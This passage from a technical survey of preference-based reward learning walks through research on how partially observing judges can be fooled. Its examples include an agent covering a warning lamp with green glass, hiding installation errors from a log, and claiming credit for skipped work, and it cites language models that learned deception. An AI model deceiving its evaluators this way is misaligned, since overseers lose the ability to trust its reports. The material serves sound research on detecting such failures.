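Suppose the factory's agent has a sensor that shows the wear, while the judge sees only the light and whether the machine ran. The judge doesn't treat the agent's decision as evidence about the wear, so the judge's probability of wear is 0.2 after a green light and 0.6 after a red one. The learner then scores running as 0.4 after green and −0.8 after red, whatever the sensor shows.

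| What the agent does | True average return | Average return the judge expects | Average overestimate | Average underestimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs good machines, replaces worn ones | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Runs after green, replaces after red | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Puts green glass over the lamp, runs every machine | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.36 |

The best policy looks worthless to this judge because the judge sees machines running under red lights. An agent trained on the judge's comparisons will ignore its own sensor and follow the light, which loses the factory 0.4 per machine. If the agent can also cover the light without the judge suspecting it, it will do so and run every machine.

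The last two columns of the table show why the failure happens in general. The return the judge expects equals the true return plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. A policy that looks better than the best policy but is actually worse must therefore have a higher overestimate, a lower underestimate, or both. Lang and colleagues call raising the overestimate *deceptive inflation*, because the policy gains approval by making the judge's beliefs too favourable. They call lowering the underestimate *overjustification*, because the policy gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. Their example of overjustification is a student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. Neither definition requires the agent to intend these effects.

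This result depends on the judge not knowing how the agent behaves. Lang and colleagues point out that an ideal Bayesian who knew the exact policy would expect the correct return on average, even without seeing anything. In the factory, such a judge would know that the agent fits the green glass, and so would value running every machine at −0.2. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic.

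The same failure affects direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without first fitting a separate utility model. Lang and colleagues argue that DPO still finds a policy that is optimal for the return that best explains the judgements, which is G_obs.

Their proofs show what training rewards with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. As evidence that this happens in practice, they cite 2024 experiments by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, in which language models learned deceptive behaviour when trained with evaluators who had only a partial view or limited time.

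### Hidden errors and unwanted reports

Lang and colleagues work through two small examples in which an agent installs software and the judge reads only a log. In the first, the agent has installed a graphics driver, worth 1, and can now try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics cards. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also discard error messages, in which case a failure leaves no trace in the log and subtracts a further r.

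If the log mentions only the driver, the agent either stopped there or hid a failure. A judge who gives probability q to a hidden failure expects a return of 1 − q(5 + r). A visible failure has a return of −4. Hiding errors therefore looks better whenever

1 − q(5 + r) > −4, that is, q < 5/(5 + r)

With r = 1, the agent stops hiding errors only when the judge is more than 83% sure that a silent log means there was a failure. Lang and colleagues trained simulated learners with different penalties and levels of suspicion, and the learners stopped hiding errors exactly where the formula predicts.

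A judge's suspicion can also lead the agent to make a worse choice. If an installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the driver, for a return of 1. But stopping produces a silent log, and a judge who thinks such a log has a 90% chance of hiding a failed attempt expects a return of −4.4. Trying the installation with error messages on has an average return of −2.5, which the judge estimates correctly. The agent therefore tries the installation needlessly, to show that it is not hiding a failed attempt.

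In the second example, the agent has installed the programming language Python and can add NumPy, a package for numerical work. The default setting logs only errors, so if the log doesn't mention NumPy, the agent either installed it successfully or stopped before trying. A verbose setting also logs success, but the judge dislikes the long output. If the judge assumes success when the log doesn't mention NumPy, the agent can skip the installation and still get credit for it. If the judge assumes the agent stopped, the agent uses the verbose setting.

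### What remains unknown when the judge's beliefs are known

One remedy is to give the learner a description of the judge's beliefs. The learner can then search for a utility whose expected returns, under those beliefs, explain the comparisons. Lang and colleagues work out exactly how much this can achieve.

Write the judge's beliefs as a matrix **B**, with a row for each sequence of observations and a column for each trajectory. Multiplying **B** by the list of returns G gives the expected returns that the judge compares. If a change G′ has an expected value of zero for everything the judge could see, so that **B**G′ = 0, adding it to G changes no comparison. But G′ also has to be the return of some utility function, that is, a sum of utilities for the states along each trajectory. The returns that fit unlimited comparisons are therefore

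G + G′ + a constant

where G′ is any change that meets both conditions. These changes form a linear subspace, since adding two of them or multiplying one by any number gives another. Lang and colleagues call this subspace the ambiguity. Potential shaping normally changes the return of every complete trajectory by the same amount, so it leaves the best policy alone. A change in the ambiguity can make a different policy look best.

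In the factory, comparisons leave as much undetermined as recorded choices did. They fully determine the utilities if the light works, but are consistent with a range of utilities if it is broken.

In the NumPy example the ambiguity also vanishes, even though the judge can never tell stopping from quiet success. Let v be the worth of having Python. The learner can calculate what it needs in three steps:

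1. An attempt to install NumPy without Python always fails and leaves an error message. Comparing it with doing nothing shows that a failure costs 1.
2. A failed attempt after installing Python has a return of v − 1, so installing Python and then stopping must have a return of v.
3. If the judge gives quiet success a probability of 0.1, the silent log has an expected return of v + 0.5. Quiet success must therefore add 0.5/0.1 = 5.

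The second step assumes that a failure lowers the return by the same amount with and without Python. This is guaranteed by the condition that returns are sums of utilities for individual states. Without that condition, the learner couldn't tell apart the two histories that produce the silent log.

The CUDA example remains ambiguous. When the installation succeeds there are no errors to hide, so the log is the same whether or not the agent used the option that discards them. Suppose the judge sees this log and thinks the two cases are equally likely. The learner could then raise the utility of success with the option from 10 to 20 and lower the utility of success without it from 10 to 0 without changing any comparison. With a 50% chance of success and r = 1, the altered utility makes hiding errors worth 8, stopping worth 1 and an honest attempt worth −1.5. Their true values are 3, 1 and 3.5.

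Lang and colleagues tested both kinds of learner on four versions of these examples, with a penalty of 1 for hidden failures and for verbose output.

| Package | Chance of success | Judge's belief about a silent log | Standard learner | Learner that knows the judge's beliefs | Best action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUDA | 50% | Hidden failure: 50% | Hides errors | Hides errors | Installs, logs errors |
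| CUDA | 10% | Hidden failure: 90% | Installs, logs errors | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy | 50% | Quiet success: 90% | Stops | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
| NumPy | 50% | Quiet success: 10% | Installs, verbose | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

The standard learner chose the wrong action every time, while the learner that knew the beliefs was right in three of the four cases. Lang and colleagues attribute the latter's success in the second CUDA case to luck, because the ambiguity is present there too. The test conditions were also favorable, since the judge was simulated and both learners received its exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of trajectories.

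In practice nobody knows a judge's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause at most proportionally small errors in the inferred returns. For example, a learner that assumes the factory judge's belief after red is 0.55 instead of 0.6 would infer utilities of 1.09 and −2.34 instead of 1 and −2. The theorem doesn't apply if there is ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some of the returns that fit the comparisons lead to worse policies than the standard learner's.

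A larger obstacle is the size of the matrix. It needs a column for every possible trajectory, which is infeasible for any realistic task. People don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex system, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what judges expect about the few features they care about, such as whether the installation worked. This would make the matrix smaller, but someone would have to choose the right features.

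### When the learner has to infer the state as well

So far the learner has known which trajectories it was comparing. In a factory with no wear sensor, the learner sees only the lights and the operators' actions, so it has to infer the wear using a model of how machines behave. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study what happens when that model is slightly wrong. They assume that judges compare expected returns under correct beliefs, so only the learner is mistaken.

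An error in the learner's model can badly distort the utilities it infers. If 40% of the factory's machines are worn but the learner's model puts the share at 10%, the learner makes the same mistake as the observer who assumed that operators knew about the better machines, and greatly overestimates the judges' aversion to running worn ones. More comparisons would only increase its confidence in the wrong utilities.

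With longer trajectories, each belief also depends on the previous one, so errors can build up. Zolnouri and Cayci bound this build-up using two overlap coefficients. The overlap between two distributions is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities. The transition overlap κ_P is the lowest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two hidden states under the same action. The observation overlap κ_Φ is the lowest overlap between the observation distributions of any two hidden states. Both coefficients also take the lowest value over all the models under consideration. A κ_P of 1 means that the next state doesn't depend on the current one, and a κ_Φ of 1 means that observations carry no information about the state.

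The stability condition is

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

If it holds, the expected distance between the learner's belief and the correct one after t steps is at most

(1 − α^t)/(1 − α) × c

where c bounds the new error that the faulty model introduces at each step. It grows in proportion to the errors in the model's parameters. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two beliefs give to any event.

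With κ_Φ = 0.5 and κ_P = 0.8, α is 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5, so the belief error never exceeds twice the one-step error. With κ_P = 0.5, α is 1.25 and there is no guarantee. Beliefs may still be accurate in that case, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It is also stricter than an earlier condition by McDonald and Yüksel, (1 − κ_P)(2 − κ_Φ) < 1, which ensures that a wrong starting belief fades. With both overlaps at 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.75, so a wrong starting belief would fade, but a wrong model adds a new error at every step.

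The factory doesn't meet the condition. The light's overlap is 0.333 + 0.25 = 0.583. When machines stay in use from day to day, a good machine that runs today is still good tomorrow with probability 0.8, and a worn one stays worn, so κ_P is only 0.2 and α is 1.8. Memory is useful when the hidden state is slow wear, but the theorem doesn't cover this case.

The condition is easier to meet when the observations are less informative, because a vague observation can't turn a small disagreement between beliefs into a large one. But vague observations also make preferences harder to learn, as with the broken light, so a small α doesn't mean the utility is easy to recover.

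Zolnouri and Cayci then examine how the belief error affects the learned utility, which they write as a weighted sum of known features. Their bound on the error in the weights has three parts. The first comes from having only N comparisons and shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. More comparisons don't reduce the other two, which come from the belief error and from a term that keeps the calculation stable when the data barely vary in some direction. Together these two shrink only with the square root of the belief error, so halving them requires cutting the belief error to a quarter.

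The bound helps explain where the error comes from, but it is very loose. In Zolnouri and Cayci's experiment, with the smallest belief error they tried, the bound allows an error of about 8 even with unlimited comparisons, while their limits on the weights and features already keep the error below about 4 in the same units. The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with trajectory length.

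Their synthetic experiments test each stage separately:

- **From model to belief.** They generated random models with 20 hidden states and ran a correct and a slightly wrong belief filter on the same histories. The gap between the two rose at first and then levelled off. It was larger for models with a larger α, and roughly proportional to the error in the model.
- **Learning the model.** Using 80,000 trajectories of 200 steps, they repeatedly estimated the hidden states and refitted the model. After 20 rounds the typical error was 42% of its starting value, compared with 29% for a near-ideal version with far more data. They had selected five models that met their conditions, with α close to 0.5, and started near the right answer.
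- **From belief to utility.** They added belief errors of a chosen size to simulated comparisons. The error in the weights fell as the number of comparisons rose from 10 to 50,000, and was generally larger when the belief error was larger.

No experiment ran the whole chain from a learned model to a learned utility, and none used human judges.

### Comparing unfinished trajectories

Judges usually see short clips because complete trajectories take too long to watch. A clip stops before the consequences are known, so a preference between two clips is harder to interpret. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) compares three scores that a judge might use.

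| Score | Formula | What affects it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial return | Σ r(s,a) | Only the utility received during the clip |
| Negative regret | Σ [Q(s,a) − V(s)] | How good each action was compared with the best available |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(s,a) + V(last state) | Utility during the clip, plus what the judge expects afterwards |

Standard RLHF assumes that judges use the partial return. In chess, such judges would have no preference between two clips from the middle of a game, even if one showed the capture of a queen, because neither side has won yet. Real judges would surely prefer the capture. A learner that assumes partial returns can fit this preference only by assigning utility to the capture itself. Marklund and Van Roy note that the reward functions learned in a 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues appeared to anticipate future rewards in this way.

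Knox and colleagues proposed that regret better describes what judges report. In their model, each action contributes its *advantage*, which is its Q-value minus the value of the state. In the corridor, turning left has a Q-value of 1 and turning right 0, so their advantages are 0 and −1. If clips end at the turn, a judge who goes by regret will prefer the left turn 73.1% of the time. A learner that assumes judges compare partial returns will infer that people value the left turn itself. This is the same mistake as using log π as a utility, and it also sends the agent into the empty room after the swap.

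When a judge is known to report regret, a learner can try to recover the utility by subtracting the future value, which it computes with its own model of the world. This works only if the judge's beliefs are correct. In Marklund and Van Roy's example, a robot on a grid has to reach a treasure, with a small penalty for each step. The judge wrongly thinks that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, next to the treasure, and so prefers a clip in which it moves left. The left edge is actually a dead end. The learner's model includes this fact, and the method assumes that the judge knows it too, so the learner infers that the judge places a high utility on being at the left edge.

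With the bootstrapped return, the learner fits a utility r and a separate function V for what the judge expects afterwards. V doesn't have to be correct. In the grid example, V is high at the left edge, and r is still a small penalty per step with a large reward for the treasure.

Comparisons can separate the two functions because V depends only on where a clip ends. In the corridor, suppose a judge compares turning left and arriving at the café with turning right and arriving at the empty room. The difference is u + 0.5c, where c is now how much more the judge expects from being in the café than from being in the room. The judge also compares two clips without actions, one of someone in the café and one of someone in the room, and this difference is c. If c is 2 and the first difference is 1, u must be 0, so people don't care which way they turn. If the judge mistakenly thinks the café has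 closed, both differences are 0, and u is still 0.

Marklund and Van Roy prove a general version for judges who imagine how each clip would continue and prefer the one with the better imagined future. If r and V together explain all of such a judge's preferences, then r ranks complete futures as the judge would. The imagined continuation can be wrong, but it has to follow the same rules after every clip, and the judge has to believe the effects of any clip eventually fade. A judge who thinks one accident would ruin the factory forever doesn't meet the second condition.

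Assuming that judges use the bootstrapped return is also the safest of the three options when their actual score is unknown. If they use partial returns, the learner can still find the right utility by setting V to zero. If they use regret, the learner also finds the right utility, provided that the judge and the agent both have correct beliefs about the environment. Learners that assume partial returns or regret generally fail when judges use the bootstrapped return.

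However, V can account only for mistaken beliefs about the future, because Marklund and Van Roy assume that the judge sees every state in the clip. If a clip shows a machine running after a green light, the judge doesn't know whether the utility so far is 1 or −2 and counts it as 0.4. A learner that uses the bootstrapped return but ignores the hidden wear will fit r = 0.4 for running after green, and an agent trained on that utility still has a reason to cover the lamp.

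## Collecting further data and testing the learned utility

When several utilities fit the data, collecting more data of the same kind won't show which is correct. For example, while the factory's light is broken, we can't use logs to distinguish utilities of 1 and −2 for running good and worn machines from utilities of 3 and −5. But the two pairs predict different behavior if someone repairs the light. With a noise scale of 1, operators would run 59.9% of machines after a green light under the first pair and 80.2% under the second. A hundred log entries after green would almost always be enough to distinguish the pairs.

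### Whether more data are needed

Before repairing the light, the factory should check whether what it would learn could change its next decision. The robust method of Lazzati and Metelli picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss. They call that loss the uninformativeness of the data for a given use. If the factory can tolerate it, it can make the decision without collecting more data.

Suppose the factory knows that running a good machine has a utility g between 0 and 3. The log with the broken light implies that 0.6g + 0.4w = −0.2, where w is the utility of running a worn machine. An engineer finds a machine with a 20% chance of being worn. The expected utility of running it is 0.8g + 0.2w = 0.5g − 0.1, which is between −0.1 and 1.4. Replacing the machine could lose up to 1.4, while running it can lose at most 0.1, so the factory should run it even though it still knows very little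 about g and w.

### Teaching in several environments

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, study how much each kind of feedback reveals about a utility. They assume that the utility is a weighted sum of known features, that everyone sees the full state, and that the teacher never makes a mistake. Each piece of feedback then says that some trajectory A is at least as good as another trajectory B, which gives an inequality

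w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) ≥ 0

where w is the list of weights and Φ is the discounted total of each feature along a trajectory. They measure ambiguity by the volume of the region of weights that satisfies every inequality.

In the corridor, the weights are u for turning left and c for being in the café. When turning left leads to the café, comparing complete visits shows only that u + 0.5c ≥ 0, which leaves half of all possible weights. Swapping the café and the room adds the inequality −u + 0.5c ≥ 0, and together they leave 14.8%. More generally, Larian and colleagues prove for noise-free feedback that if a new environment allows feature differences that no combination of trajectories in the old one can produce, then some wrong weights fit unlimited feedback from the old environment but fail in the new one.

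To see how common this is, they sampled 200 grids of six cells and computed the region of possible weights left by all the optimal demonstrations in each. Some grids left only a thin wedge, while others left a much larger region. So how much an observer can learn depends heavily on where people act.

They also compared four kinds of feedback in one small grid.

| Feedback | What one query shows | Ambiguity left after 1 to 20 queries | Rank with unlimited queries (1 = least ambiguity) |
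| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration | At each state visited, the chosen action is at least as good as every alternative | Least at every budget | 3 |
| Comparison | One trajectory is better than another | Large at first, close to demonstrations after 15 to 20 | 1 |
| Correction | An improved trajectory is better than the agent's own | Falls slowly, then levels off | 2 |
| Emergency stop | Halting is better than continuing | Most | 4 |

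A single demonstration implies many inequalities, so it is the most informative type of query when there are few queries. But comparisons can show which of two bad trajectories is worse, which demonstrations never do. Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons leave less ambiguity than unlimited feedback of any other kind, provided that at least one comparison adds something new.

Their teaching method first picks the environments that add the most new inequalities, then picks the most informative queries within them. They tested it on 50 simple grids and 50 grids containing lava, with 10 of each held out, and repeated everything ten times. Regret is how much less reward the learned policy gets than the best policy. On the held-out simple grids, the method had zero regret with every kind of feedback, while the same number of randomly chosen queries left substantial regret. On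 the held-out lava grids, they report regret near zero, but their map of all 50 lava grids shows an average regret of 0.188 for emergency stops and zero for the other three kinds of feedback.

Even weak feedback can be useful if it comes at the right moment. With random queries in the lava grids, emergency stops worked better than comparisons. People press stop when the agent is about to enter the lava, which has by far the largest weight, whereas two random trajectories rarely differ in whether they touch it.

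These results probably overstate what a real observer could achieve. The method uses the true weights to list every inequality before choosing any queries, and anyone who had those weights could give them to the agent directly. The experiments show how much well-chosen data can reveal. An observer who doesn't know the utility would have to choose the data another way, for instance by looking for situations where the remaining candidate utilities disagree.

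### Asking before acting

An agent can also ask about a preference when it needs to know it. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, consider an agent that carries out T tasks for a user. They call a task ambiguous if, given everything the agent knows, its best guess has at least a fixed probability ε₀ of being wrong. It follows that if a fraction γ of the tasks are ambiguous, an agent that never asks makes at least ε₀γT errors on average.

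If the agent instead asks k questions with m possible answers before each ambiguous task, the expected number of errors on those tasks is at most

γT × m^(−k)

If 30% of 1,000 tasks are ambiguous, two questions with four answers each would reduce the errors to at most 300/16, or about 19.

The proof assumes that preferences don't change, that answers are truthful, and that the questions are balanced, meaning that every possible answer cuts the probability of a wrong action to at most 1/m of what it was. This is a stronger condition than dividing the options evenly. Suppose the user wants one of eight equally likely drinks. A yes-or-no question that rules out four of them reduces the chance of a wrong guess only from 7/8 to 3/4, but the condition requires at most 7/16. Three questions that each halve the options still identify the drink, but the error doesn't fall at the rate in the formula.

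Questions don't help if the agent is confident and wrong. Liang and colleagues consider a user whose preference changes once, at a random time, when nothing in the tasks reveals the change. An agent that never learns from its mistakes is wrong on at least about a quarter of the tasks on average. An agent that is corrected after its first mistake and learns the right action from the correction makes only one mistake per change.

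They tested both kinds of feedback with agents based on language models. The agents kept written notes on each user's preferences and could ask at most one question per task. The users were simulated, with 40 in a household setting and 20 in online shopping. After a learning period, the agents took a test in which they could rely only on their notes. Every user's preferences then changed, and the agents repeated the learning period and the test.

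| Feedback during learning | Household, first test | Household, after the change | Shopping, first test | Shopping, after the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, no notes | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household setting, the agent that could only ask did worse after the change than an agent with no notes. It had stopped asking because its old notes seemed to answer every question. Adding questions to corrections raised the success rate by 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points, but the household gains are small compared with their margins of error. Questions helped mainly earlier, by preventing mistakes with new users. Because the agents could ask only once per task, the experiments don't test how errors fall as the number of questions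 grows.

The wording of a question matters when the state is hidden. If the factory's agent asks whether to run a machine after a green light, the owner's answer depends on how likely they think the machine is to be worn. If the agent instead asks about a machine with a known 25% chance of being worn, it can tell from the answer whether the loss is 2 or 4, whatever the owner believes about the light.

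### Fit to held-out choices

How much testing a learned utility needs depends on its purpose. Skalse and Abate point out that a utility used only for imitation doesn't have to match the person's real intentions. A reviewer who wants to know what someone values needs stricter tests, and should start with the easiest one, checking whether the utility predicts choices that the learner didn't train on.

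Accuracy alone can mislead because softmax choices are partly random. In the original factory, someone who knew the operators' exact utilities and beliefs could predict only 64.5% of their choices. Comparing predicted and actual percentages, separately for different histories, is a better test. In the factory with two readings, suppose operators remember both but the network receives only the second. It will predict that operators run 59.5% of machines after a second green, which is correct on average. Grouping the same choices by the first reading shows that operators run 48.0% after red then green and 67.8% after two greens, so the network lacks information that the operators remember.

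Even a perfect fit can't rule out a shaped utility such as log π.

### Prediction after the environment changes

The next test is to change how the world works and predict what people will do. When the factory's supplier improves, the true utilities and log π give predictions for good machines that differ by only 7 percentage points, so telling them apart reliably takes about 700 choices. In the corridor, the predictions differ by 46 points after the café and the room are swapped, so about 15 choices are enough. A reviewer should therefore look for changes for which the candidates' predictions differ widely.

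A prediction can fail because the learned utility is wrong or because people haven't heard about the change. Asking them what they expect to happen would help distinguish the two.

### Training a new policy

A utility that predicts choices well may still contain errors that a policy can exploit. A reviewer can test for this by training a new policy on the learned utility and scoring the result with a measure they trust. In the factory, the reviewer could open a sample of machines to check for wear, since the agent may have covered the light.

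Tien, He and colleagues (2022) ran this test on three simulated robot tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They generated 324 trajectories per task by adding different amounts of random action to a skilled policy, and used the true utility to label the better trajectory in each of the 52,326 pairs. They trained a network to learn a utility from these comparisons. They then trained a policy on the learned utility for a million steps and compared it with a policy trained on the true utility, averaging over three runs.

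| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with the learned utility | Success with the true utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. The feeding robot tried to move the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. In the training data the spoon nearly always approached from the front, so the network had learned that further in one direction was better, rather than closer to the mouth. This is called causal confusion, where a model relies on something that merely accompanies the real cause in the training data.

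The high accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the held-out comparisons came from the same mixture of skilled and random behaviour. Many of them must have paired an obviously good trajectory with an obviously bad one. They also did not test how the network would evaluate a fast spin.

A bad policy may also result from poor training rather than a bad utility. Skalse and Motwani's group list this as a weakness of testing a utility by retraining, along with the computation it requires. Tien and colleagues separate the two explanations by scoring both the good and the bad policy with the learned utility. In all three tasks the bad policy scored higher, so the utility was at fault. On a simulated running robot, with the same number of comparisons, the good policy scored 816 and the newly trained one 191. In that case the learned utility ranked the two policies correctly, but training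 had failed to find the better one.

Hidden information made the problem much worse. The feeding policy succeeded 97.3% of the time when the network learning the utility had information about the food, but only 4.0% of the time when it didn't, because the robot spilled the food while bringing the spoon to the mouth. A policy trained on the true utility still succeeded 99.0% of the time without that information. So an agent's observations may be enough for it to act well but not enough for learning what counts as success.

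Retraining in the original environment can also miss an error. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. An agent that has learned to run to the right gets a perfect score until someone moves the coin. Reviewers should therefore also retrain and score policies in changed environments.

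### Distances between utility functions

When a trusted utility function is available, for example in a simulator, the reviewer can compare it with the learned one without training a policy. Subtracting one from the other doesn't show whether they lead to the same decisions. Doubling every utility can create a large difference without changing any decision. If all the utilities are close to zero, flipping their signs creates only a small difference, even though it reverses the ranking of policies.

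Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that ignore such harmless differences. One version works as follows:

1. Pick any policy and compute its value V(s) in each state under each utility.
2. Replace r(s,a) with r(s,a) − V(s) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′). This removes potential shaping, because shaping changes V by exactly the amount needed to cancel it.
3. Divide each result by its overall size, so that the unit of utility doesn't matter.
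4. Measure the ordinary distance between the two results.

In the corridor, for the policy that turns left half the time, the true utility before the swap gives 0.5 for turning left after step 2 and −0.5 for turning right. Log π gives the same values, so the distance is 0. After the swap, the true utility gives −0.5 and 0.5, while the values from log π don't change. Dividing each pair of values by its size and subtracting gives a distance of 2, the largest possible. The reviewer therefore has to calculate the distance for the environment in which the agent will work.

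Skalse and colleagues prove that a small distance between two utilities limits the loss from improving a policy according to one instead of the other, and that a large distance means a large loss is possible. An older distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), removes shaping without using the transition probabilities, so it works when the dynamics are unknown. However, Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC provides neither guarantee for their measure of loss.

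The EPIC distance also depends on which states the reviewer includes. Tien and colleagues compared a feeding utility learned from perfect judgements with one learned from judgements that were occasionally wrong. The utility from noisy judgements was closer to the true utility on the training states (0.136 compared with 0.165), but further away on the states that the new policies visited (0.164 compared with 0.130). Hiding the food had a clearer effect, raising the distance from 0.165 to 0.684 on the training states alone, so EPIC would have revealed that failure before anyone trained a policy.

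Without a trusted utility to compare against, a reviewer can measure the distance between two utilities learned from the same data. If the distance is large, the data leave something important undetermined. A small distance is weaker evidence that the utilities are correct, because both networks may have made the same mistake.

### Which inputs the network relies on

A reviewer can also measure how much the learned utility changes when each input changes slightly. For the reaching robot, Tien and colleagues found that the utility rose a little with the arm's speed, which should not have mattered. The effect was small on the training data, but when the arm spun, its speed grew large enough to outweigh everything else. The reviewer should therefore also consider how far a policy can push each input.

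Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved the reaching robot, but it didn't help with feeding, where the network had misused a relevant input. The utility should rise as the spoon approaches the mouth and fall once the spoon has passed it, but the learned utility kept rising. For scratching, more data and a larger network were not enough. Performance improved sharply only when the researchers added an input that showed directly whether the robot had scratched the itch.

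In the factory, the equivalent check is to cover the lamp in a simulator and leave the wear unchanged. If the learned utility of running the machine rises, the network is relying on the lamp's colour. Probing the network's memory for its belief about wear would not reveal this.

Tien and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish states in the training data from those the new policy visited, and used it to estimate how much the two sets differed. The estimate was 4.7 when the food was visible and 45.7 when it was hidden. Such a jump is a useful warning because detecting it requires no trusted utility. The estimate is less useful as something to optimise, because a policy they penalised for leaving the training data exploited errors in the classifier and did even worse. It may be safer to collect new comparisons of what the policy does and then retrain the utility.

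### From symptoms to causes

The same symptom can have several causes, so the table gives the most likely one and a way to check it.

| Symptom | Likely cause | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions are right on average but wrong for particular histories | Missing memory | Give the network more of the history and see whether the errors disappear |
| Estimated utilities change when people's information changes, although their tastes should not have | Wrong belief model | Ask people how likely they think each state is |
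| Held-out choices fit well, but predictions fail after a change that people know about | Shaping ambiguity | Add choices from the changed environment and estimate the utility again |
| People seem to want an outcome that nobody wants, such as running a burning machine | Wrong choice rule | Estimate how often people err in decisions where their utilities are already known |
| A new policy scores well on the learned utility and badly on a trusted measure, in situations unlike the training data | Too little coverage | Collect comparisons of the new policy's behaviour, then retrain and score it again |
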